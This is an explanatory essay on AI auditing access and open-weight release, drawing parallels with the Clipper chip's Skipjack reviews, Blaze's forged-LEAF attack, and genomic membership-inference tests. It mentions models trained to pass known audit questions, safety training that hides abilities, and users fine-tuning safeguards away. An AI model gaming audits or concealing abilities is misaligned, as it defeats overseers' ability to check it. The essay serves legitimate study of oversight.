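# Open Weights, Interpretability Tools and Who Can Oversee AI

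## What auditing an AI system requires and who can do it

A company that builds a large AI model decides how much of it outsiders may see. The company can publish the model for anyone to download, publish software for examining the model's inner workings, give access to a few chosen auditors, or keep everything in-house. This choice determines who can look for faults in the model and affects who can use it to do harm.

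The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by hand. During training, a computer feeds the network enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the units connect, make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and a large enough computer can run it. When a user types a question, the network calculates its answer layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every input.

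A person who opens a file of weights sees only a long list of numbers, about 405 billion of them for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand what goes on inside a model, including why it produced a particular answer. Interpretability tools are software and trained components that turn activations into something people can read.

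A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, but the developer usually withholds the training data and training code. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, training code and documentation. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", but the label is contested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, issued one for AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) summarize it, the definition requires code, parameters and "data information", which is less demanding than requiring the data itself. Llama doesn't meet most definitions of open source, because its licence is restrictive and the only code Meta publishes is for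 running the model.

### Three kinds of access

An audit is a structured check of a system by someone who reports what they examined and what they found. Its value depends heavily on what the auditor could access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into categories that others have since adopted.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This access suits questions such as whether a publicly available chatbot will give out dangerous instructions if someone asks in the right way. The auditor can test this by asking in as many phrasings as time allows. Company documents cannot answer the question, and neither can a copy of the weights alone, because developers often filter a model's inputs and outputs, and the answer depends on the whole system. Since the possible inputs are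 practically endless, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access means being able to read or change a model's weights and internal activity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also record the model's activations while it reads messages from both groups, then train a classifier (a small separate program) to predict a user's politics from the activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on. Casper and colleagues regard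 such a failure as stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless transcripts. However, a classifier may fail only because it is a poor one, and success would show that the information is present, not that the model panders.

White-box auditors can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Safety training often hides a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can reveal the ability.

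Outside-the-box access covers information about the model: its training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. Auditors need this kind of access to properly determine whether a developer trained a model on child-abuse material. Casper and colleagues point to work by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. These researchers could search for it because they had the data, whereas a model's weights don't include a list of the documents used to train it.

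An auditor with white-box access can also query the model, and various "grey-box" arrangements give access to only some of the internals. Outside-the-box access is separate, so a group that downloads an open-weight model can query it and study its internals but still not know what went into making it.

An auditor also can't learn from a model's weights how the company behaves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of the leading developers should examine the organization as well as its models, including how it guards against theft, uses unreleased models internally and makes decisions about safety. Practice fell far short of this when they surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only black-box access, usually under confidential contracts, and depended on companies' goodwill to get any access.

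Casper and colleagues base their case for deeper access on a survey of techniques, not on an experiment comparing auditors with different levels of access. Industry has disputed the need for deeper access. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

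### What a group needs besides access

Oversight capacity is the ability to examine a system and have someone act on the findings. To have it, a group needs access, tools, computing power, skill and standing.

Auditors use software tools to attack, test and interpret a model. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that auditors still lacked tools they needed, and that nobody could yet explain in detail the mechanisms inside the most advanced models.

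Computing power is easier to price. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible, meaning that people have the practical means to use it. The paper estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each, even with the weights rounded to save memory. At the original precision, the chips cost about $300,000, before servers and electricity. Renting chips costs less at first, and smaller models run on a personal computer. But a small model can't always substitute for a large one in an audit, because some abilities appear reliably only at the larger size.

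The skill needed to audit an AI system is scarcer than it looks from outside. After the evaluation group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods in advance, because getting a model to perform near its limits is a research problem in itself and most of the expertise is inside AI companies. Ordinary users face a more basic version of this problem. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models on their own machines, and found that a steep learning curve and fragmented software put people off. A consumer group or a small regulator would presumably find it harder, since these users were enthusiasts.

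Standing is an auditor's freedom to publish, together with the power to make a developer or a regulator respond. A group that downloads a model gains some of that freedom because it need not sign a confidentiality agreement for access, but it gains no power to make anyone respond. An invited auditor may have the opposite problem, where the company listens but controls what is published. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) warns that a developer who can stop auditors from informing the right people can keep the findings from having any effect. Its list of requirements is the nearest published parallel to the five conditions: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Independence covers who picks and pays the auditors, who sets the scope, who grants access and who decides what happens to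 the results.

Suppose 1,000 groups can download a model. Of these, 100 have the computing power to run it, 20 of those 100 also have the tools and skill to interpret it, and 3 of those 20 can also make the developer respond. The table starts from these invented figures and changes one condition at a time.

| Change (all figures invented) | Can download | Can run | Can interpret | Can make the developer respond |
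|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| 1,000 more groups can download the model, none with the hardware to run it | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| A donor gives computing time to 400 groups without trained staff | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 3 |
| A free tool and a course reach 30 groups that can already run the model | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 3 |
| A law makes the developer answer any group that can interpret the model | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

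The last column counts the groups that meet every condition, so it can never exceed the number that meet the rarest one. Here, neither doubling the downloads nor improving the software raises that count. The law raises it, but only because 20 groups already met all the other conditions.

Real groups don't fit these categories so neatly, and they can work together. A university laboratory that can find a fault may pass it to a newspaper or regulator that can get a reply, and the two then count as one capable group. The 17 groups that can interpret the model but can't get a response on their own can therefore still contribute to oversight.

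### Watching the model and watching its use

Everything so far concerns oversight of the model: what it can do, how it works and what went into it. Oversight of use is the separate activity of seeing what people do with the model and stopping them when they do harm.

A developer that runs a closed model as a service can log requests, limit how many a customer sends, block an account, and repair a fault for every user on the same day. It loses most of this control if it publishes the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists this loss among the distinguishing properties of open models, since the developer cannot take back access once the weights are out, or monitor or moderate what people do with copies on their own machines. Sites that host downloads can remove a model, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete existing copies. A company that rents out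 an open-weight model on its own servers can still monitor its customers' use.

When a model is closed, the company holds the usage logs, and the public learns only what the company chooses to report. Publishing the weights lets many groups inspect the model but takes away the company's oversight of how it is used.

### The two claims

Advocates of releasing model weights say it allows more independent scrutiny. Meta was the most vocal advocate among large companies in 2023, and EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI also published models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes openness as something to defend "as a global priority". Advocates argue that large models behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and that some abilities are discovered only months after release, so many people with different expertise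 need to examine them. These people need the weights because some behaviours appear only after fine-tuning. Advocates add that when anyone can download a model, the developer cannot choose a friendly auditor or exclude a critical one. Bengio and colleagues accept a cautious version of this argument, in which release widens the pool of people who can test a model and makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws.

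Some opponents argue that release multiplies misuse, and others that real capacity stays with those who have the computing power and staff. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the case about misuse in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argue that openness tends to favour defenders in ordinary software, because flaws are usually easy to patch and updates spread automatically. A flaw in an AI model may have no clean fix. Even if a fix exists, nobody can make users install it, and those who want the model for harmful work have good reason not to. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too risky to release, at least at first, and that developers should look to alternatives such as controlled access for approved researchers.

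Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) make the main argument about concentration in *Open (For Business)*. Seger and colleagues quote their view that "even maximalist varieties of 'open' AI" do not extend access to the resources needed to build a model from scratch, which is when developers make the decisions that shape it. Seger and colleagues take a milder view. They note that people use "democratizing AI" to mean wider participation in its development, use, profits or governance, and judge that open release helps most with development and least with governance. Even the help with development is limited, because few outsiders have the money, data and staff to work at the cutting edge, and the original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements. Later papers have continued the argument about concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that 96% of recent AI advances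 came from industry, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that a model's creators keep authority over its design and release even when it is open.

In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder and colleagues object that powerful actors steer policy their way with both the claim that openness benefits democracy and the claim that it endangers safety, so their criticism of openness does not make them allies of those who would restrict release.

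Their argument is also about building models, and examining one costs far less. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while the chips in Solaiman and colleagues' estimate cost a few hundred thousand. A university department that could never train such a model might well be able to afford to study one. Releasing the weights could therefore increase the number of groups able to find problems without changing who controls AI development. Those groups would still need law, a contract or public pressure to make a developer answer them.

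## The Clipper chip: invited experts and public review of a secret cipher

Cryptographers had to choose between invited and public review long before AI developers did. From 1993 to 1998, outsiders examined the Clipper chip, a US government encryption system, with three kinds of access. Five invited experts read its secret cipher, a researcher experimented with a sealed device, and later anyone could download the cipher and try to break it. Few other cases allow such a close comparison of what each kind of access can reveal.

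### How Clipper was meant to work

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and only someone with the key can easily unscramble it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that attached to a telephone and encrypted calls with DES, the government's standard cipher for unclassified data. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed a replacement. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices.

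The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The chip, which nobody would be required to buy, would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher, and let police with legal authority for a wiretap recover the key.

The chip worked as follows. Two telephones agree on a session key, a fresh number of 80 bits (80 ones and zeros) that encrypts a single conversation. The sending chip then produces a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which is 128 bits long and has three parts:

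- the session key, which the chip has encrypted with a "unit key" of its own (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, a short number that the chip calculates from the other data so that the receiver can test whether the LEAF is valid (16 bits)

The sending chip encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share. The receiving chip will not decrypt anything until it has a LEAF that passes the test.

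Police tapping the line would record the LEAF along with the call. They would decrypt the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number, and take that number and their legal authorization to two escrow agencies, each holding one component of the chip's unit key. They would then combine the components to get the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

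The system depended on keeping Skipjack secret. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible device without a proper LEAF and get strong encryption that the police could not read. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal computer standards, gave this reason in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994), calling a classified algorithm "essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow solution". The government restricted inspection of the cipher to keep control over its use, much as a developer does with a closed model.

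The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, objected at once, arguing that "an algorithm cannot be trusted unless it can be tested" and that people would trust only a standard open to independent experts (EFF, 1993). The White House had already offered, as a compromise, to show the cipher to respected experts from outside the government, who would then publish their findings.

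### Five experts and five weeks

The experts were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They met for three days in June 1993 at a supercomputing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Skipjack's designer explained the reason for every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how the agency had tried to break the cipher. The five then worked separately for nearly four weeks and met again for three days in July. They published their conclusions in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) on 28 July, just over five weeks after the first meeting.

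The invited experts had very good but temporary access. Denning worked at the NSA, as some assessors now work inside AI companies. She ran tests on a Cray supercomputer with help from the agency's programmers. Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew. Tuchman studied how well the chips would resist attempts to take them apart and copy the design.

In several tests, the panel looked for known kinds of weakness. They checked whether Skipjack's output looked random and whether it showed any statistical link to the key or the message. They tried keys of all zeros and all ones, and looked for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key. Denning also analysed Skipjack's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the outputs differ. None of this work revealed a weakness.

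The panel drew three conclusions. First, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack by brute force, which means trying every possible key, would cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES did in 1993. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys to try, and 24 halvings take 36 years. Second, the panel saw "no significant risk" that anyone would find a shortcut faster than brute force. Third, Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy. The panel concluded that publishing the cipher would harm law enforcement and reveal classified design techniques, but would not help anyone read an encrypted message.

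Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a review on the scale of the NSA's own, or of the work done on DES, would have taken many person-years, more time than they had. They concentrated instead on the NSA's design and evaluation process and ran a few tests themselves. Their confidence that no shortcut existed therefore rested heavily on NSA staff's account that dozens of evaluators had attacked Skipjack, many for at least a year, and had failed. The panel's tests could have caught a crude flaw, but a weak cipher can also produce output that looks random.

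The panel was also only partly independent by the criteria that Anderljung and colleagues later proposed for AI auditors. The government picked the members, controlled their access and supplied the computer. At the time, Maher was working on the AT&T telephone device that would use the chip. These ties don't show that the panel got anything wrong, but outsiders couldn't repeat its work to check.

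The report covered only the cipher because parts of the key-recovery system were still being designed. The panel left the system as a whole for a final report, although NSA staff had already briefed it on the LEAF. NIST received comments on the proposed standard from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. Many objected that they had too little technical and operational information to comment properly. NIST answered this broader complaint in part by saying that independent experts had examined the algorithm, and it approved the standard in February 1994.

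### A test card at Bell Labs

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research division. After NSA staff gave a briefing there, he and a colleague asked, half-jokingly, whether they could post a summary online, and the NSA agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with a prototype plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files. The card contained a chip related to Clipper, with the same key-recovery system. The NSA asked only that he try it out, and agreed that he could publish his results.

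Blaze had black-box access. He could not see Skipjack, the family key or the checksum formula, but he could send the card as many LEAFs as he liked and see which ones it accepted. He decided to find out how the card forced people to send a valid LEAF.

In the experiments Blaze (1994) describes in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, the card rejected a valid LEAF if he changed any single bit, and it rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key. But the receiving card doesn't have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it can't check whether the parts that the police need are real. It can only test the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

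A user could therefore feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, and send that string in place of the LEAF. Each try took 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the fake and decrypt the message as usual. Police who opened the fake LEAF would find random numbers where the serial number and session key should be. Blaze built a working file-encryption program that did this. If both people modified their software, they could skip the search, because the receiving card could generate a LEAF and feed it back to itself.

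NIST played down the finding. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, pointed out that users' messages were as secure as before and that the delay, 28 minutes in Blaze's draft, was too long for a telephone call. Blaze had made both points himself. However, the delay matters less for email and stored files, and he calculated that 60 cards working together would find a fake LEAF in under 45 seconds. A spokesman for AT&T, which had its own Clipper telephone to defend, told CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994) that the weakness affected the card and not the telephone, whose users could not access the LEAF. He also conceded that Clipper had never been tested in this way.

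The designers had already known about the weakness. NIST explained their reasoning in a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list of privacy activists in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Industry had first opposed any checksum because errors on a noisy line could make the device hard to use, then accepted one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took up 80 bits, and the designers had lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make chips. That left 16 bits for the checksum.

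An outsider could suspect the problem without a card. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with suggesting in an online forum in January 1994 that the checksum might be open to this kind of guessing. With the card, Blaze could confirm that nothing else in the system stopped the attack and measure how long it took.

Blaze's freedom to publish probably mattered more than his access. Officials had privately accepted a weakness in a national wiretapping system, and after his paper, it was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Some AT&T executives could not see why he would publish it, but Bell Labs managers defended him. The NSA's technical response barely slowed the attack. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the agency considered a longer checksum but instead made the card reset after ten wrong guesses, which lengthened the average search from 42 minutes to 46.

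In 2011, Blaze thought his paper might have made Clipper fail sooner, but that the plan would have failed anyway. Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free, and a growing database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip.

### Skipjack in public

The government eventually published Skipjack for reasons unrelated to review. The Department of Defense (1998) announced on 23 June 1998 that it was declassifying the cipher so that companies could make products compatible with Fortezza, the card that had grown out of Blaze's prototype. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and could get it only by declassifying the cipher. He added elsewhere on Schneier on Security that most people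 who needed the military's new messaging system lacked working hardware for the card, and that the system could not switch to another cipher.

The specifications for Skipjack and a companion key-exchange algorithm went online the next day. They ran to 23 pages, according to *Skipjack and KEA specs online* (Taylor, 1998).

A group of Israeli cryptographers including Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of differential cryptanalysis, posted its first results on 25 June, after several hours of work. Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 steps called rounds. Cryptographers usually start by attacking versions with fewer rounds, to see how close they can get to the full cipher. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, showed how to break a 16-round version faster than by brute force. They called the result very preliminary but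 thought it might mean that Skipjack lacked "huge margins of safety".

Five days later the group published *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998), an attack on a version that kept all 32 rounds but left out four of the cipher's 320 XORs, simple operations that combine two strings of bits. By 2 July, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) described an attack on a version missing only three. A personal computer could break that version in seconds.

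Three members of the group went on to attack 31 of the 32 rounds. They presented the work at a conference in 1999, and the full account is Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. A block has four parts, and the cryptographers proved that if two blocks differ only in the second part before a certain run of 24 rounds, they cannot differ only in the first part after it. An attacker can therefore guess a key, use it to work through the rounds on either side of the run, and look for this impossible pattern. If the pattern appears, the guess was wrong. The attacker eliminates most possible keys this way and tries the rest one by one.

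Nobody could carry out this attack in practice. It takes about 2^78 steps, which is only four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys. It also requires at least 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and more than two million terabytes of memory. The attack doesn't extend to the full cipher, because with the 32nd round included, eliminating wrong keys takes longer than trying every key.

The public reviewers also made mistakes, which other public reviewers caught. A second group announced attacks on as many as 28 rounds. In 2001 the cryptographer Louis Granboulan found problems in several of these, and only the group's 16-round attacks were valid.

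### What each kind of access could reveal

The public attacks never showed the panel to be wrong about the full cipher, and the flaw Blaze found was in a part of the system that the panel's report did not cover, so neither shows that the secret review failed. The table shows how far reviewers with each kind of access could answer four questions about the system.

| Question | Panel, 1993 | Blaze's card, 1994 | Published cipher, from 1998 |
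|---|---|---|---|
| Does the full cipher have a shortcut? | Found none, relying heavily on the NSA's own tests | Could not see the cipher | None among the attacks that Biham and colleagues listed in 2005 |
| How close do known attacks come? | Gave no measure | Could not see the cipher | 31 of 32 rounds |
| Can users block key recovery? | Left for a later report | Yes, in about 42 minutes | Yes, by writing software without a LEAF |
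| Will the escrow agencies keep the keys safe? | Left for a later report | Could not examine them | Could not examine them |

Publishing Skipjack added most to public knowledge of how close attacks come to breaking it. The panel had told the public that the cipher was safe. In 1998, cryptographers showed that it was safe, but only by a thin margin, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a cipher for another twenty years. The panel may have known this, but its report contains no results for shortened versions of the cipher.

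Publication also removed the time limit. The panel could apply only the methods it knew in the summer of 1993. Biham and colleagues note that earlier cryptographers had used impossible events but had no general way to build long impossible differentials. Once Skipjack was public, people could try a new method on it as soon as someone thought of one.

The reviewers differed in more than access. The public had years to study the cipher, compared with the panel's five weeks. Shamir and his colleagues were also among the best in the world at this kind of attack, and five people of that calibre with the classified documents might have found the same thin security margin in 1993. The case is therefore only a rough guide to what another group could have done with the same access.

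When the government published Skipjack in 1998, it also let anyone write a program that used the cipher without a LEAF, which the secrecy was meant to prevent. By then this mattered little, because Clipper had already failed and people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had other strong ciphers. Publishing Skipjack in 1993 would have defeated the plan from the start. The good results of 1998 therefore don't show whether a developer should publish something whose use it can still control.

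### Three checks from other systems

Three later cases test whether publication reliably leads to safer systems, and whether secrecy can protect a weak one.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. NIST published it as part of a standard in 2006, with two constants that the NSA had supplied. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a conference talk that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number relating them. Anyone with that number could predict all later output from a small sample. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having done this, and they could not tell from the published standard whether anyone had. Schneier and others publicly warned against using the method, yet it stayed in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in one of its products. NIST advised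 against it only in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a back door. Some of Juniper's firewalls still used it at the end of 2015. Reviewers had the access and skill to find the problem within about a year, but no power to make anyone act on it.

TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s, shows what can happen when ciphers aren't published. Police forces, armies and power companies in many countries use it, and its ciphers stayed secret for more than 25 years. Researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, extracted them from a radio and published their findings in 2023. One of the ciphers, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can search in about a minute. ETSI, which is responsible for the standard, denied that this was a back door and said that export rules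 had determined the cipher's strength. The researchers found no comparable weakness in TEA2, the cipher meant for European emergency services. Most independent reviewers couldn't examine the ciphers while they were secret, but determined people could still buy a radio and extract them, and an intelligence agency could have done so years earlier without telling anyone.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. A programmer left out a check on the length of a request, so an attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, including passwords and keys. Anyone could read the faulty code from its release in March 2012, but more than two years passed before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the bug. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000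 a year in donations. After the bug became public in April 2014, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

Heartbleed is the standard objection to the "many eyes" argument that bugs in open code are found quickly because so many people can look. The programmer Eric Raymond popularized the argument in the late 1990s. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think the argument holds to some extent for AI models, since researchers everywhere can test an open-weight model for bias or dangerous answers. But even when many people can look, few may do so. Skipjack attracted some of the world's best cryptographers within a day because it was a famous secret and breaking it would bring prestige. Reading OpenSSL line by line was dull work, and hardly anyone was paid to do it.

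### Why a model is harder to review than a cipher

A cipher like Skipjack is small enough to describe in a few pages, and it encrypts a block with 128 table lookups and 320 XORs. An expert can understand every step, remove three of them and work out what changes. A large model's weights come from training, and nobody can read them in this way. Publishing the weights gives outside researchers something to experiment on, so they start out closer to Blaze with his card than to Shamir with the specification. Unlike Blaze, though, they can also look inside the model and change it.

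Cryptographers also agree on what counts as breaking a cipher. An attack that finds the key in fewer steps than brute force is a break, even if it needs too much computation to run in practice, and other experts can check the arithmetic, as Granboulan did. There is no single definition of failure for a language model. The same answer about a poison may help a doctor and a murderer, and two competent auditors can disagree about whether the model should have given it. The comparison with ciphers works better for some narrow questions that have clear answers, such as whether a model will recite a particular copyrighted text. But while cryptographers can report that an attack breaks 31 of a cipher's 32 rounds, nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model is to behaving dangerously.

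Faults in a model are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs, as Seger and colleagues argued, and can also be harder to explain. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can notice the habit, but without the training data they can only guess at the cause. A company that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to fix it, as it would with a closed model.

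## Genomic data: from open files to controlled access

Unlike a cipher, genetic data comes from people, and a file that lets strangers check a scientist's result may also let them learn that a particular person has a disease. Over thirty years, geneticists went from releasing DNA sequences every day to controlling access to most data about individuals through committees, contracts and locked computer platforms. Their experience gives a rough idea of who loses the ability to check results when access is restricted, and how well the restrictions work.

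### Daily release

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators from the US, the UK, France, Germany and Japan met in Bermuda to plan the work. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw sequence data on the internet immediately, give nobody early access, and not seek patents on it. A few groups worried that their institutions or governments would refuse to go along.

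Under these Bermuda principles, laboratories were to release any assembled stretch of at least 1,000 letters as soon as possible, and some centres would do so automatically every day. Laboratories were to send finished sequence straight to the public databases. One aim of the meeting, quoted in *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the policy, was to keep large centres from "a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information".

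Scientists had usually released data when they published a paper, if at all. Now a small laboratory searching for a disease gene could use a sequence the day after a large centre produced it, and anyone who had sequenced the same stretch of DNA could compare the two and report errors.

Outsiders could also check the project's conclusions without anyone's permission. When its scientists published a draft of the genome in February 2001, they suggested that bacteria had passed hundreds of genes directly to the ancestors of humans and other vertebrates. By June two groups, one at a non-profit institute and one led from a drug company, had reanalysed the public data and rejected most of the claim. Many of the genes were probably ancient ones that the few invertebrates sequenced by then had lost.

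The project could be this open because its sequence combined DNA from a small number of anonymous donors, with no medical records attached. The studies that followed needed thousands of patients.

### How an average can give a person away

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic differences that are more common in people with a disease. Researchers test each participant at hundreds of thousands of markers, which are positions in the DNA where people often differ by a single letter. Everyone has two copies of most markers, so a person can carry a given version on neither copy, one or both, which geneticists write as a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The average of these frequencies across a group is the allele frequency, the share of all the group's copies that are that version.

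Researchers used to publish these averages freely but withhold the individual records, because they assumed nobody could pick out one person from an average over a thousand. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that this was wrong in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. They were trying to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present in a forensic mixture from many people, but the same calculation works on a table of published averages.

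The person doing the test needs the target's own genetic data, perhaps from a saliva sample, along with the study's averages and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each marker, they calculate:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Y is the target's allele frequency, Pop is the reference population's and M is the study's. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, ignoring its sign. D is positive when the target's frequency is closer to the study's than to the population's.

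Suppose 30% of copies in the population are of a certain version, and a study has 100 participants. If the other 99 average exactly 0.30, a participant who carries one copy (Y = 0.5) raises the study's average to 0.302. D is then 0.200 − 0.198, or 0.002. The tester can learn nothing from this one value, because in a real study the other 99 people would differ from the population by much more through chance alone. But chance moves the average towards the target at some markers and away at others, whereas the target's own DNA always moves it towards the target. Over enough markers, the random differences largely cancel and the target's small effects add up.

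To measure the total effect, the tester divides the mean of D by its standard error, the amount by which that mean would typically vary by chance:

T = mean(D) / (sd(D) / √s)

Here sd(D) is the standard deviation, which measures how much D varies between markers, and s is the number of markers. In an invented example, the mean is 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.05 and there are 50,000 markers. The standard error is 0.05 divided by the square root of 50,000, or about 0.00022, so T is about 4.5. If the target had not been in the study and the test's assumptions held, a value this high would occur about once in 250,000 tries. With 500 markers and the same mean and standard deviation, T would be 0.45, which is not evidence that the target was in the study.

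Homer and colleagues first tested the method on simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 people drawn from 1,423 real genetic records. With 10,000 to 50,000 markers, they could detect someone who made up as little as 0.1% of the group. They then mixed real DNA in the laboratory. Some mixtures contained DNA from 41 or 47 people, and others contained those people's DNA diluted with that of 184 more. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the contributors they looked for and wrongly flagged nobody, even where each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA.

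In mixtures of DNA from just two people, the test also flagged the contributors' close relatives. This is an error in forensic use and a further privacy problem, because someone could use a parent's DNA to test whether their child was a participant.

A match could be damaging if, for example, the study's averages came from patients with schizophrenia. A published table of averages should also be easier to match against than the blends, because it doesn't have the noise that laboratory measurements add.

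The method is less reliable than these results suggest. It depends on a reference population that closely matches the study in ancestry, and it treats each marker as separate evidence although people inherit neighbouring markers together. Rosemary Braun and colleagues tested it on public genetic data in 2009 and found far more false positives than the theory predicted. In practice, a T of 4.5 could therefore be much weaker evidence than the figure of one in 250,000 suggests. The tester also needs to have the target's genetic data already, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using the method against a real participant.

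### The NIH closes its tables and reopens them

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, opened a database called dbGaP in 2006 to share the results of these studies. Anyone could download the averages, but researchers had to apply for individual records. In August 2008, as Homer and colleagues' paper came out, the NIH withdrew the averages from public view and required an application for them too. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts took down similar tables.

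To get data from dbGaP, a senior researcher describes a project and lists the datasets it needs. An official at the researcher's institution also signs the request, and both promise to keep the data secure, not to pass it on and not to try to identify anyone. A committee of government staff then decides whether the project fits what the participants agreed to, since some people consent only to research on a particular disease. The committee isn't responsible for judging the applicant's hypothesis. This matters for oversight because a researcher who wants to challenge an earlier finding doesn't have to persuade the people who made it.

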